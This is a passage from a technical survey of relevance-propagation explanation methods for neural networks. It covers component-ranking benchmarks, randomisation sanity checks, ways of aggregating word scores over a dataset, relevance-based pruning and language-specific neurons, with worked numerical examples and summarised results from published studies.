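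In these experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the usual rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates, but left the gradient through attention unchanged instead of holding the attention weights constant. The improvement must therefore come from the rules they used.

The normalisation rule is a likely source, as a small example suggests. Take the vector (3, 4) again, which RMSNorm turns into (0.85, 1.13). If patching replaces this vector with (5, 0), the output becomes (1.41, 0):

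| | Change in the first output | Change in the second output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.57 | −1.13 |
| Estimate with a constant denominator | 0.57 | −1.13 |
| Estimate from the gradient | 0.91 | −0.68 |

The estimate with a constant denominator is exact here because both vectors have the same length, so the denominator doesn't change. The gradient describes a very small step, but the step here is large. Replacing one name with another may often leave a vector's length roughly the same. Deleting part of the vector shortens it, and holding the denominator constant then causes the errors described earlier. The rule may therefore be more accurate for patching than for deletion.

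High correlations can also hide errors in the ranking. Jantsch and colleagues compared their method with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 prompts of the same type. The ordinary correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39. About 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order was close to arbitrary. Among the remaining heads, the rank correlation was 0.905. The method is therefore useful for finding the few most important components, but a high correlation may reflect only a small part of the model.

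### Keeping only the best components

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether the top-ranked components work together, which patching one component at a time doesn't show. It keeps a set of top-ranked components and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a second prompt. It then measures what fraction of the original logit difference remains and averages this over sets of different sizes. Some components reduce the logit difference, so replacing their activations can raise the result above 1. Ranking the components at random gives about 0.25.

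Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, used this benchmark to compare several versions of LRP on twelve combinations of a task and a model. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers:

| Method for ranking components | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 |
| RelP, attention weights held constant | 0.72 |
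| RelP, ordinary gradient through attention | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

AttnLRP did about as well as Integrated Gradients with a tenth of the backward passes. The second version of RelP in the table, the one Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, differs from AttnLRP mainly in that it doesn't halve the relevance at products in the attention layers. Each of these products therefore doubles the relevance that flows through it, as we saw for gradient times input. This doubling could explain the large difference between the scores of RelP and AttnLRP.

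On the task with the two names, this version of RelP scored 1.41 for GPT-2 Small but 0.25 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is no better than a random order. In the earlier experiments, its correlations for the closely related Qwen2-0.5B had all been above 0.9. Those correlations don't guarantee a good score on the benchmark, because the earlier experiments compared components only with others of the same kind, while the benchmark ranks attention heads and feed-forward layers together.

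Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by training. Each training step keeps a random number of components and adjusts their scores to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible. This is close to what the benchmark measures, which partly explains the method's lead. Its results still show that much better rankings exist than any LRP produced.

On the benchmark's public test set, ranking components by their individual effects, measured exactly by patching one at a time, gave an average score 0.92 below Matryoshka Attribution, while AttnLRP was 0.74 below it. The effects of removing parts one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many together, as with the repeated words in a film review.

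The best treatment of attention may depend on whether the scores are for tokens or components. For tokens, the scores of You and colleagues agreed better with single deletions when they ignored the softmax. For components, AttnLRP clearly beat both versions of RelP. Jantsch and colleagues varied the share of relevance that goes through values rather than queries, keys and gates. Their token scores were best when values and the corresponding feed-forward path received 50% to 70%, and their component scores were best at about 20%. One explanation is that a component may matter mainly because it directs attention, while a token usually matters for the information it carries.

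### Rules that ignore the later layers

All these tests change an input or an activation. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that changes the network instead. It replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't explain the prediction, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

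In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied this test to LRP and related methods, using 200 photographs with two large image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and also testing a small network. Of the methods with a modified backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. The basic LRP rule doesn't have the problem either, but they count it as a gradient method because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks.

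They also found the mathematical reason the alpha-1-beta-0 rule fails, which is that the product of its matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, as described earlier. Each column of the first matrix is an arrow pointing into the region where all coordinates are positive or zero. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives new columns that are weighted sums of the old ones, so the new arrows lie between the old arrows. With each layer the arrows move closer together, until they all point in nearly the same direction.

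Suppose that every layer has two neurons and divides relevance according to the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can start with all the relevance on the first neuron or all of it on the second, as if we were explaining two different classes:

| Layers crossed | Start on the first neuron | Start on the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
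| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the starting point hardly matters. The relevance still adds up to 1 in every row, so a conservation check would not detect this.

Sixt and colleagues proved this convergence for sequences of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the researchers also measured how far the convergence had gone by sending random relevances down from a chosen layer and checking how similar the results became. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ prevented convergence but produced noisy heatmaps.

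Sixt and colleagues tested their explanation on DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other as it works back through the layers. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports the explanation. The result matters most for image networks, where rules that favour positive contributions are common. LRP for language models usually applies the epsilon rule to linear layers, and the theorem doesn't cover that rule.

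Binder and colleagues reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the test is a poor way to rank explanation methods. A method that produces random noise passes easily because its heatmap changes every time. Randomising the upper layers doesn't alter the activations below them, so a channel with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output of the random layers. Even a correct heatmap should therefore change only partly.

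*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that the heatmaps of these methods represent the input information the network used rather than rating individual inputs. Sarpong and Commey similarly attribute such failures to people using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. On this view, a heatmap that outlines an animal can be useful even if it doesn't show why the network chose one species over another.

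Neither reply removes the problem for someone who wants to explain a particular class. Sixt and colleagues applied the alpha-1-beta-0 rule to a fully trained VGG-16 to explain two scores for the same photograph, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The two heatmaps were practically the same. After they scaled both to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference was 0.0004. The objections to the randomisation test don't apply to this example, because it involved no random weights.

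## Aggregating word and feature scores over a dataset

A token score applies to one prediction. To claim that a complaint classifier relies on the word "refund", we have to combine the word's scores from many texts, and the formula we use can change which words rank highest.

### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose a word occurs $n$ times in a dataset, with the scores $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The common figures are

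$$\text{sum} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k, \qquad \text{mean absolute value} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |R_k|, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_k R_k$$

Three invented words are enough to make them disagree:

| Word | Occurrences | Scores | Sum | Mean | Mean absolute value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 each | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
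| B | 2 | 2 each | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 3 in ten texts, −3 in ten | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The sum ranks A first, the mean ranks B first, and the mean absolute value and the maximum rank C first.

Each text has its own surrogate over token presence. The sum of a word's scores is how much the outputs of all these surrogates would fall in total if we deleted the word from the dataset. Adding the sums for all words to the surrogates' constants gives the total of the model scores being explained. The other three figures don't add up in this way.

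A word's mean score is the average contribution of one occurrence. It is the right figure for predicting what the word will contribute in a new text, if the word has occurred often enough to give a reliable average.

The mean absolute value measures how strongly a word affects the scores, regardless of direction. Word C might be "cold", which counts towards a complaint in a review of a soup and against one in a review of a beer. Its mean of zero suggests that the model ignores it, although it raises or lowers every score by 3. With absolute values, however, errors in the word scores no longer cancel. A word whose scores vary at random between −0.5 and 0.5 has a mean near zero but a mean absolute value of about 0.25.

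The maximum is the highest score a word or feature receives in the dataset, and it is useful for finding texts to read. It depends on a single occurrence and never falls as the dataset grows, so frequent words are more likely to have a high maximum.

Sums and means rank words differently only because some words occur more often than others. In a table of measurements, every feature has a value in every record, so the sum and the mean rank the features in the same order.

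### Frequent words and rare words

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes opposite errors that come from summing and averaging a word's scores. A word such as "the" occurs so often that small errors in its scores can add up to a large sum. A word that occurs only once, in a text where it happened to matter, can have the highest mean.

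Their experiments use Anchor instead of LRP, but the problem is the same. Anchor replaces other words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a word is an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when that word is kept. One score for a word over the whole dataset is the square root of the number of times it was an anchor, which ranks words in the same order as a sum. Another is the fraction of its occurrences in which it was an anchor, which is a mean.

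For a model that separates spam from genuine reviews of toys, the first figure put "not", "but", "it" and "the" at the top of the list for genuine reviews. The second put "narrower", "tipping" and "expanding" there. A simple remedy is to ignore words with fewer than five occurrences, which would remove word B from the example above. Mor and colleagues also propose a figure that handles both errors at once. With their default setting, it ranks words by

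$$2\,\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}$$

where $A^+(w)$ counts the occurrences of word $w$ as an anchor and $A^-(w)$ counts the others. Suppose "the" makes up 4% of all anchors and 8% of all other occurrences. Its value is then zero. If "broke" makes up 2% of the anchors and 0.1% of the rest, its value is 3.9%, while a word that was an anchor once in 10,000 cases and never occurred otherwise gets 0.02%. On the toy reviews, this list began with "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke" and "small". To use the formula with LRP, one would first have to decide how high a score must be to count as an anchor.

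To compare the figures, the researchers deleted each list's top 20 words one after another from every text in the class and measured the average fall in the class's probability. The fraction did worst, and their own figure did about as well as the count. The test favours frequent words, though, because deleting a word that occurs in two texts out of 10,000 can hardly change the average, however important the word is in those two.

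They also wrote short sentences around some of the top words and appended each sentence to every text of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". These are only a few examples written by hand, but they support the claim behind a list of top words, that each word influences the model even in texts where it did not originally occur.

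### Normalisation and the explained class

Adding up raw scores gives the most weight to texts with large scores. Suppose "late" scores 6 in a text whose largest absolute score is 12, and "refund" scores 0.3 in a text where 0.3 is the largest. "Late" ranks far above "refund" on raw scores, but if we first divide each score by the largest absolute score in its text, "late" gets 0.5 and "refund" gets 1.

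In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) normalise relevance in this way for models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. One of these models, Cell2Sentence, reads a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active gene first. When they normalised relevance within each cell and summed it over many cells, it was concentrated at the start of the list. They point out that this doesn't prove a bias towards early positions, because the most active genes may be the most informative.

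Normalising the scores within each record gives every record equal weight, but the normalised scores no longer add up to the model outputs they explain. It also magnifies the scores in records where no input mattered much. Raw scores are therefore better for dividing up the model's total output, and normalised scores for describing a typical record.

The choice of explained score matters just as much. Suppose a word always adds 3 to the logit for "complaint" minus the logit for "no complaint". If we explain whichever class the model predicted, the word gets 3 in texts classified as complaints and −3 in the others. Word C has the same scores, but here the word's effect is constant and only the sign of the explained score changes between texts. Explaining "complaint" in every text would give 3 each time.

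### Typical words of a newsgroup topic

Arras and colleagues combined LRP scores over a dataset in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, the study of newsgroup posts on twenty topics. They trained their models on 11,314 posts and tested them on 7,532 posts from a different period. A convolutional network like the one in the deletion tests classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly, compared with 80.10% for the linear classifier from the first section, a support vector machine (SVM).

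To find the typical words of a topic, they explained that topic's score for all 7,532 posts, regardless of each post's true or predicted topic. They then sorted the words by relevance and kept the 20 with the highest single scores, which is an aggregation by maximum.

The network's words were related to the topics, and some of them did not occur in the training posts at all. The network can use such words because their embeddings resemble those of words it has seen. The SVM has no weight for a word outside its vocabulary, and its lists contained some odd entries:

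| Word in the SVM's list | Topic | Rank | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| pat | space | 7 | 54.1% of its occurrences in the training posts are in this topic |
| henry | space | 13 | 79.1% of its 201 occurrences are in this topic |
| nicho | space | 20 | it occurs in only nine training posts, all in this topic |
| she | medicine | 20 | repetition in a single post, as described in the first section |

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is better at identifying relevant words, though they call this a subjective judgement. But the names and the pronoun are different kinds of error. The SVM did learn to associate "henry" with space, so the list correctly shows an association that would cause errors on posts by another Henry.

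The entry for "she" is weak evidence of how the SVM treats medical posts in general, and a mean over posts would probably have ranked the word much lower. The SVM also has one input per vocabulary word, so its score for "she" covers every occurrence in a post, whereas the network scores each occurrence separately. Repetition can therefore move a word up the SVM's list but not the network's, and this part of the difference doesn't reflect how well either model captures the topic.

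Two explanation methods can also produce similarly good word lists for a dataset but disagree about individual texts. Arras and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the lists when they used the squared gradient instead of LRP. They then compared the two methods within single posts, using the network and 1,165 posts on three topics. The methods agreed on the most relevant word in 81.9% of posts, the top two in 42.6% and the top four in 4.0%. A convincing list of typical words is therefore weak evidence that the individual explanations behind it are right.

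### An index of explanatory power

Arras and colleagues also wanted to compare the explanations of the two models with a number. They started from the document vectors described earlier, in which each embedding value is weighted by its own relevance:

$$v_d = \sum_t R_{t,d}\,x_{t,d}$$

Here $t$ runs over the words of a document and $d$ is an embedding dimension. For the SVM, the vector lists the relevance of every word in the vocabulary. The researchers explained the predicted topic of each document, so they did not need the true topics to build the vectors.

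They then scaled all vectors to the same length and split them at random into two halves. They assigned each post in one half to the most common topic among its $K$ nearest neighbours in the other half. The index is the accuracy of this procedure, averaged over ten random splits, for the best value of $K$:

| Weighting of the words | Network, vectors of 300 numbers | SVM, vectors of 70,631 numbers |
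|---|---|---|
| LRP, separately for each dimension | 0.808 | – |
| LRP, one score per word | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Squared gradient, separately for each dimension | 0.799 | – |
| Squared gradient, one score per word | 0.777 | 0.784 |
| Tf-idf | 0.682 | 0.759 |
| Equal weights | 0.621 | 0.667 |

They conclude that the network has more explanatory power than the SVM, since its best value is 0.808, compared with 0.798 for the SVM. This advantage is significant only at the 10% level and requires weighting each dimension separately. With one score per word, as in a heatmap, the SVM has the higher value.

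Another problem is that the vectors contain the model's answer, because the backward pass starts from the predicted topic. Two posts with the same predicted topic therefore tend to get similar vectors, whether or not the highlighted words make sense to a person. The best values of the index, 0.808 and 0.798, are almost the same as the accuracies of the two models, 0.802 and 0.801, so the index may mainly measure how well the vectors preserve the prediction. The index does show that relevance is a much better weighting than tf-idf for this purpose, but tf-idf is computed without any prediction.

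### Complaints by topic

A model often behaves differently on different groups of texts in a dataset. In *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023) therefore rank words for parts of a dataset as well as for the whole. They trained a convolutional network to recognise complaints among 35,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants, hotels and beauty businesses. Reviews with one or two stars counted as complaints and those with four or five as non-complaints. They ran LRP on the complaints and combined the scores across all these reviews and within each topic.

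| All reviews | Restaurants | Hotels | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| misleading | incomplete | disappointing | worst |
| tasteless | miserable | worst | disappointing |
| miserable | tasteless | horrible | rude |
| worst | worst | unacceptable | horrible |
| disappointing | embarrassing | rude | disgusting |

"Tasteless" ranked second in the whole dataset but was missing from the top 20 for hotels and for beauty, so the overall list would mislead someone who manages hotel reviews. Further down the lists, each topic had its own words, such as "undercooked" for restaurants, "smell" for hotels and "charges" for beauty. Many of the top words were common to several topics, and Jalali and colleagues suggest this partly explains why one model for all three topics worked slightly better than three separate ones.

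Splitting by topic also helps with words like C. If "cold" counts towards a complaint in restaurant reviews and against one in bar reviews, its mean score is zero overall but 3 and −3 for the two topics. Splitting helps only if the groups match the contexts in which the word's effect changes.

The three separate models had more words associated with one gender among their top words, including the first names "Tina" and "Natalie". Jalali and colleagues warn that a model that relies on women's names could be biased, though they expect a small effect because the names are rare. The finding is also uncertain because the names are rare. Their filter removed words that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the reviews, which is fewer than three in a training set of 26,250, so a name can pass because of a few angry reviews of the same employee.

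Jalali and colleagues note that each top word contributes very little to the model as a whole and occurs in only a small percentage of the texts, so a user may have to review at least 100 words. They also ran LRP only on complaints, so their ranking can't show how often the same words push satisfied customers' reviews towards the wrong class.

### Causal links in time series

The mean absolute value suits questions about whether an input matters at all. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses it to find out which variables in a system influence which others, and after what delay. The researchers train a transformer to predict the next value of every variable from a window of past values. They then compute, for each target variable $i$, source variable $j$ and delay $\ell$,

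$$G_{ji}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|R_{ji}^{(\ell)}\bigl(x^{(n)}\bigr)\right|$$

where $R_{ji}^{(\ell)}(x^{(n)})$ is the relevance of the past value for the prediction of $i$ in sample $n$. For each target, the $k$ candidates with the highest values count as causes.

A theorem in the paper motivates the absolute value. It assumes that causes act with a delay, that the window is long enough to include them, that hidden variables create no false dependencies and that effects never cancel exactly. Under these assumptions, a past value is a direct cause of the target if and only if the squared slope of the target's log-probability with respect to that value is above zero on average. Squares can't cancel, so an influence that is positive in some situations and negative in others still counts. The theorem covers squared slopes, and mean absolute relevance is a practical substitute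 for them.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with known causes. The table shows F1 scores, which are high only if a method finds most of the true links and reports few false ones. PCMCI and VAR-LiNGAM are statistical methods that, in the versions tested, look for linear relations, and TCDF uses a neural network:

| Data | Mean absolute relevance | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM | TCDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
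| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Nonlinear, 25 variables | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

On linear data, VAR-LiNGAM did at least as well as relevance. Relevance did better on nonlinear data but still made many mistakes. The rule for choosing links also helped. The simulated variables had three causes each on average, and on linear data the accuracy dropped noticeably when $k$ was far from three. An analyst of real data doesn't know the average number of causes.

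The method's main weakness is hidden variables. With ten of them in the linear system, it still detected every true link, but only 44% of the links it detected were real. Some of the false links may be due to suppressor variables, discussed earlier. If a hidden variable disturbs two measured ones, the model can use one to correct the other, and the one it uses receives relevance without being a cause.

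Links with a high mean relevance often had a high variance too, which made it hard to say how certain a link was. The researchers therefore ranked each target's candidate causes within every sample and averaged the ranks. True links had better average ranks, and their ranks varied less from sample to sample. Like dividing by the largest score in a text, ranking stops a few samples with extreme relevances from dominating the result.

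### Gene rankings tested on other cells

A ranking computed over a dataset should also hold for new records, so it can be tested on records that were not used to compute it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this with a model that predicts how the activity of 128 genes changes after an intervention on one of them. They ranked the genes by relevance in one set of cells, then masked them in that order in a separate set.

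Masking the most relevant genes first changed the predictions more than masking the least relevant first. The difference between the areas under the two curves was 0.491, where zero would mean that the order made no difference. Combining the relevances of all the cells that the model processes together gave a difference of 0.508. The rankings therefore carried over to new cells and did not merely reflect accidents of the first set.

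The gene relevances reflected the biology much less well. The cells were simulated, so the researchers knew which genes regulate which others. The relevances matched the direct links in the true network only modestly better than those in 999 randomly rewired versions, in which every gene kept its number of links. They also did not show whether one gene raises or lowers another's activity. A ranking can therefore describe the model well but the cells badly, particularly when the model's predictions are imprecise, as they were here.

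An average over cells can also hide variation between them, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' work on recognising cell types shows. Two closely related cell types can share marker genes, which biologists use to identify them. The researchers used a higher-order version of LRP to separate the relevance that arises within the shared markers from the relevance that involves other genes. The relevance within the markers was close to zero, while the relevance involving other genes varied widely between cells. The markers therefore helped to tell the two types apart mainly in combination with other genes.

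### Why the average is not a linear model of the network

Mor and colleagues describe LRP as extracting a linear model from the network and using its coefficients as scores. This is accurate for one text, but a dataset of 10,000 texts yields 10,000 linear models, and their average is not necessarily a linear model of the network as a whole.

The network with two inputs from the first section shows what goes wrong. Take the points (3, 1) and (1, 3), where its scores are 5 and 6, as the dataset and use the basic rule:

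| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients at (3, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Coefficients at (1, 3) | −3 | 3 |
| Mean coefficient | −0.5 | 1 |
| Relevances at (3, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| Relevances at (1, 3) | −3 | 9 |
| Mean relevance | 1.5 | 4 |
| Mean fall in the score when the input is set to zero | −0.5 | 1.5 |

As the first section noted, the linear model built from the mean coefficients is wrong at both points, returning −0.5 and 2.5 instead of 5 and 6.

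The mean relevances do better in one respect. They add up to 5.5, which is the average of the two scores. They correctly divide the average score between the inputs, just as sums over a dataset divide its total. But they are not the mean coefficients multiplied by the mean inputs. In general,

$$\operatorname{mean}(x_i\rho_i) = \operatorname{mean}(x_i)\operatorname{mean}(\rho_i) + \operatorname{cov}(x_i, \rho_i)$$

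and the covariance is zero only if an input's coefficient has no linear relation to its value. Here $x_1$ is large exactly when its coefficient is positive. Its mean coefficient is therefore negative and its mean relevance positive, so the two averages disagree about whether $x_1$ counts for or against the score.

The mean relevances also do not give the average effect of removing an input. On average, removing $x_1$ raises the score by 0.5, whereas its mean relevance implies a fall of 1.5. The individual surrogates can misestimate the effect of removal, as we saw earlier, and their errors need not cancel over a dataset.

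In a linear model, a word's coefficient is the same for every text, so its mean over the dataset is the model's weight for that word. If the inputs are also the presence or absence of words, and we leave out the bias, the word's mean relevance per occurrence equals that weight too. In a deep network, a word's coefficient can differ in every sentence, so its mean depends on the mixture of sentences in the dataset as well as on the model. For example, a dataset with more sentences about beer and fewer about soup would give "cold" a different mean, even if the network were the same.

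Someone who needs a single linear model can fit one to the network's outputs on the whole dataset. For the two inputs above, $1.125u_1 + 1.625u_2$ returns 5 and 6, and its coefficients are very different from the averages. No linear model can match this network on every input, however. At (2, 2), the network returns 2 and the fitted model returns 5.5.

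## Aggregating the relevance of internal components and clustering explanations

On its way to the input, the backward pass gives every neuron a relevance. Adding up the relevances of an attention head's neurons gives a score for the head, and the same works for an image filter or a whole layer. These scores are easier to combine over a dataset than word scores, because a model has the same neurons for every input. If $R_{t,i}(x^{(n)})$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ at token $t$ of input $n$, a natural score for component $c$ is

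$$\bar R_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\sum_t\,\sum_{i \in c} R_{t,i}\bigl(x^{(n)}\bigr)$$

Because relevance is conserved, the scores in each layer sum to the whole explained score, so adding a neuron's relevance to an input's would count the same relevance twice.

In the worked example of the backward pass, the output is $3h_1 + h_2$, so setting $h_1$ to zero lowers it by 3, which is the neuron's relevance. The drop equals the relevance for any neuron that feeds directly into a linear output. Removing a component further down can also change how the layers above behave, so the drop may differ from its relevance. Researchers therefore have to check a relevance ranking by removing components and running the model again.

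### Attention heads in a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, ranked the heads of transformers that translate from English into Russian, German or French. Each model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has six layers of eight heads. For every word the model generated, they explained the highest logit, added up the relevances of each head's neurons and divided by the total for all heads in the layer. They then averaged these scores over all words generated for a set of held-out sentences. Because of the division, the scores rank heads within a layer but can't show which layers matter most.

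In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest. Many had a recognisable role, such as attending to the next or previous word, or linking a verb to its subject. In the first layer, the most relevant head attended to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its largest attention weight to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

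Voita and colleagues used an older rule for products, which divides relevance in proportion to the factors. If the factors are 3 and 1, the first receives three quarters of the relevance, although setting either to zero would make the product zero. A head's relevance therefore depends partly on the scale of the numbers it multiplies.

To test whether the other heads were necessary, they gave each head a gate that could switch it off and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. On a standard translation dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25 points. When 17 heads were left, they still filled all the roles.

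This supports the ranking only indirectly. Training determined which heads to remove without using their relevance. It also changed the encoder's weights, and some roles moved to other heads. Removing heads from the unchanged model in order of relevance would have been a more direct test.

### Pruning by relevance

In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) removed components in order of relevance to make image networks smaller. They used the alpha-1-beta-0 rule and summed the relevance of each convolutional filter over all positions in the image. They started every backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the explained score, so that images with confident predictions did not dominate the ranking. They then removed the 5% of filters with the lowest relevance, trained the network further and repeated the process.

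They compared LRP with three other criteria: the size of a filter's weights, the size of its gradient, and a first-order Taylor estimate of how much removing it would change the training loss. The table shows the accuracy on test images, in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Before pruning | Weights | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 15 types of scene | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
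| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 60% | 99.4 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| ResNet-50, 15 types of scene | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50, 8 types of sports event | 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 94.2 |

Further training lets a network recover from poor choices, so these results understate how much the criteria differ. In another experiment, Yeom and colleagues specialised networks for three randomly chosen classes, using ten images per class and no further training. LRP's largest lead over the weight criterion was 27 percentage points for VGG-16, 48 for ResNet-18 and 30 for ResNet-50.

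LRP rankings also depended less on the choice of images. In small test networks, they ranked the neurons repeatedly with different samples and compared the 250 neurons that would be removed last under each ranking. Two LRP rankings shared about 93% of these neurons on average, while two Taylor rankings shared about 48%. This fits the earlier finding that relevances under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule don't jump when a ReLU switches on or off.

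However, the rule has a disadvantage for pruning, because it gives no relevance to a neuron that only lowers the score. In the earlier network $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_2)$, pruning would therefore remove the second ReLU first, and the network would return $x_1 + x_2$ instead of $x_1$ for non-negative inputs.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues extended attribution-guided pruning to language models in 2025, using it to compress them, find circuits and correct unwanted behaviour. Deciding which score to explain is harder for language models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The score of the answer token, which is the obvious choice, saturates in all such models. Pruning by importance for that token destroyed the models' ability to reason but barely changed their perplexity,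 a measure of how well they predict text.

One can also rank components without a backward pass. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each attention head by how much the loss on a task rises when that head is masked. This measures the effect of removal directly, but only for one head at a time.

### Neurons for one language

A component can also matter for only some inputs. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons in LLaMA2-7B that the model needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. They used AttnLRP to score the neurons of the feed-forward layers and added up each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text. Instead of averaging over texts, they computed the kurtosis of each neuron's scores in each language:

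$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathrm{E}\bigl[(R - \mu)^4\bigr]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have scores far from the rest. The researchers selected neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

Kurtosis does not depend on how large the relevances are. A neuron whose relevance is 4 in half of the Vietnamese texts and 6 in the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A neuron with a relevance of 0.1 in one text out of a hundred and zero in the others has a kurtosis of 98. The first neuron contributes far more to Vietnamese predictions, but the second would rank higher in the selection.

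Le and Li tested the selected neurons by setting their outputs to zero. For comparison, they did the same with equally large random sets. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language, in per cent:

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Random, same size as the English set | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
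| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same size as the Chinese set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, same size as the Vietnamese set | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

The Vietnamese set of neurons is the clearest success. Removing it lowered accuracy in Vietnamese by 15 points, compared with 1 point for removing random neurons. But it also lowered accuracy in English by more than 10 points. The Chinese set failed this test, because removing it lowered accuracy in Chinese less than removing random neurons did.

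The English set is less specific than it appears from the raw numbers. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25%. Removing the English set eliminated about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English, but about three quarters of it in Vietnamese. Le and Li describe the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive", which fits the Vietnamese set better than the other two.

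Le and Li also removed the Vietnamese set from the chat version of the model, which has had further training, without selecting the neurons again. Accuracy fell by 12 points in Vietnamese and by only 2 to 3 points in English and Chinese, so the set was more specific to Vietnamese in the chat model than in the model they had used to find it.

### Word clouds for hidden features

A ranking shows which components matter but not what they respond to. We can find what a hidden neuron responds to by starting the backward pass there instead of at the output, so that the neuron's activation becomes the explained score. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used this to let people correct text classifiers.

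Their convolutional networks turn a text into 30 numbers, called features, and a linear layer computes the class scores from them. Each feature responds to phrases of two, three or four words and takes its value from the phrase that activates it most. The researchers explained each feature for every training text and drew the resulting phrases as a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activated the feature more. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

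In the first experiment, ten people looked at each cloud and judged which class it suited, if any. The researchers compared these answers with the weights of the linear layer. If people read a cloud as positive but the network counts the feature towards negative reviews, something is wrong. Someone can then switch the feature off through a mask $Q$ in the linear layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)f + b\bigr)$$

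Here $f$ contains the features, $W$ the weights and $b$ the biases. All entries of $Q$ start at 1, and setting a column to zero disconnects one feature from every class. The researchers then retrain the linear layer with the features fixed.

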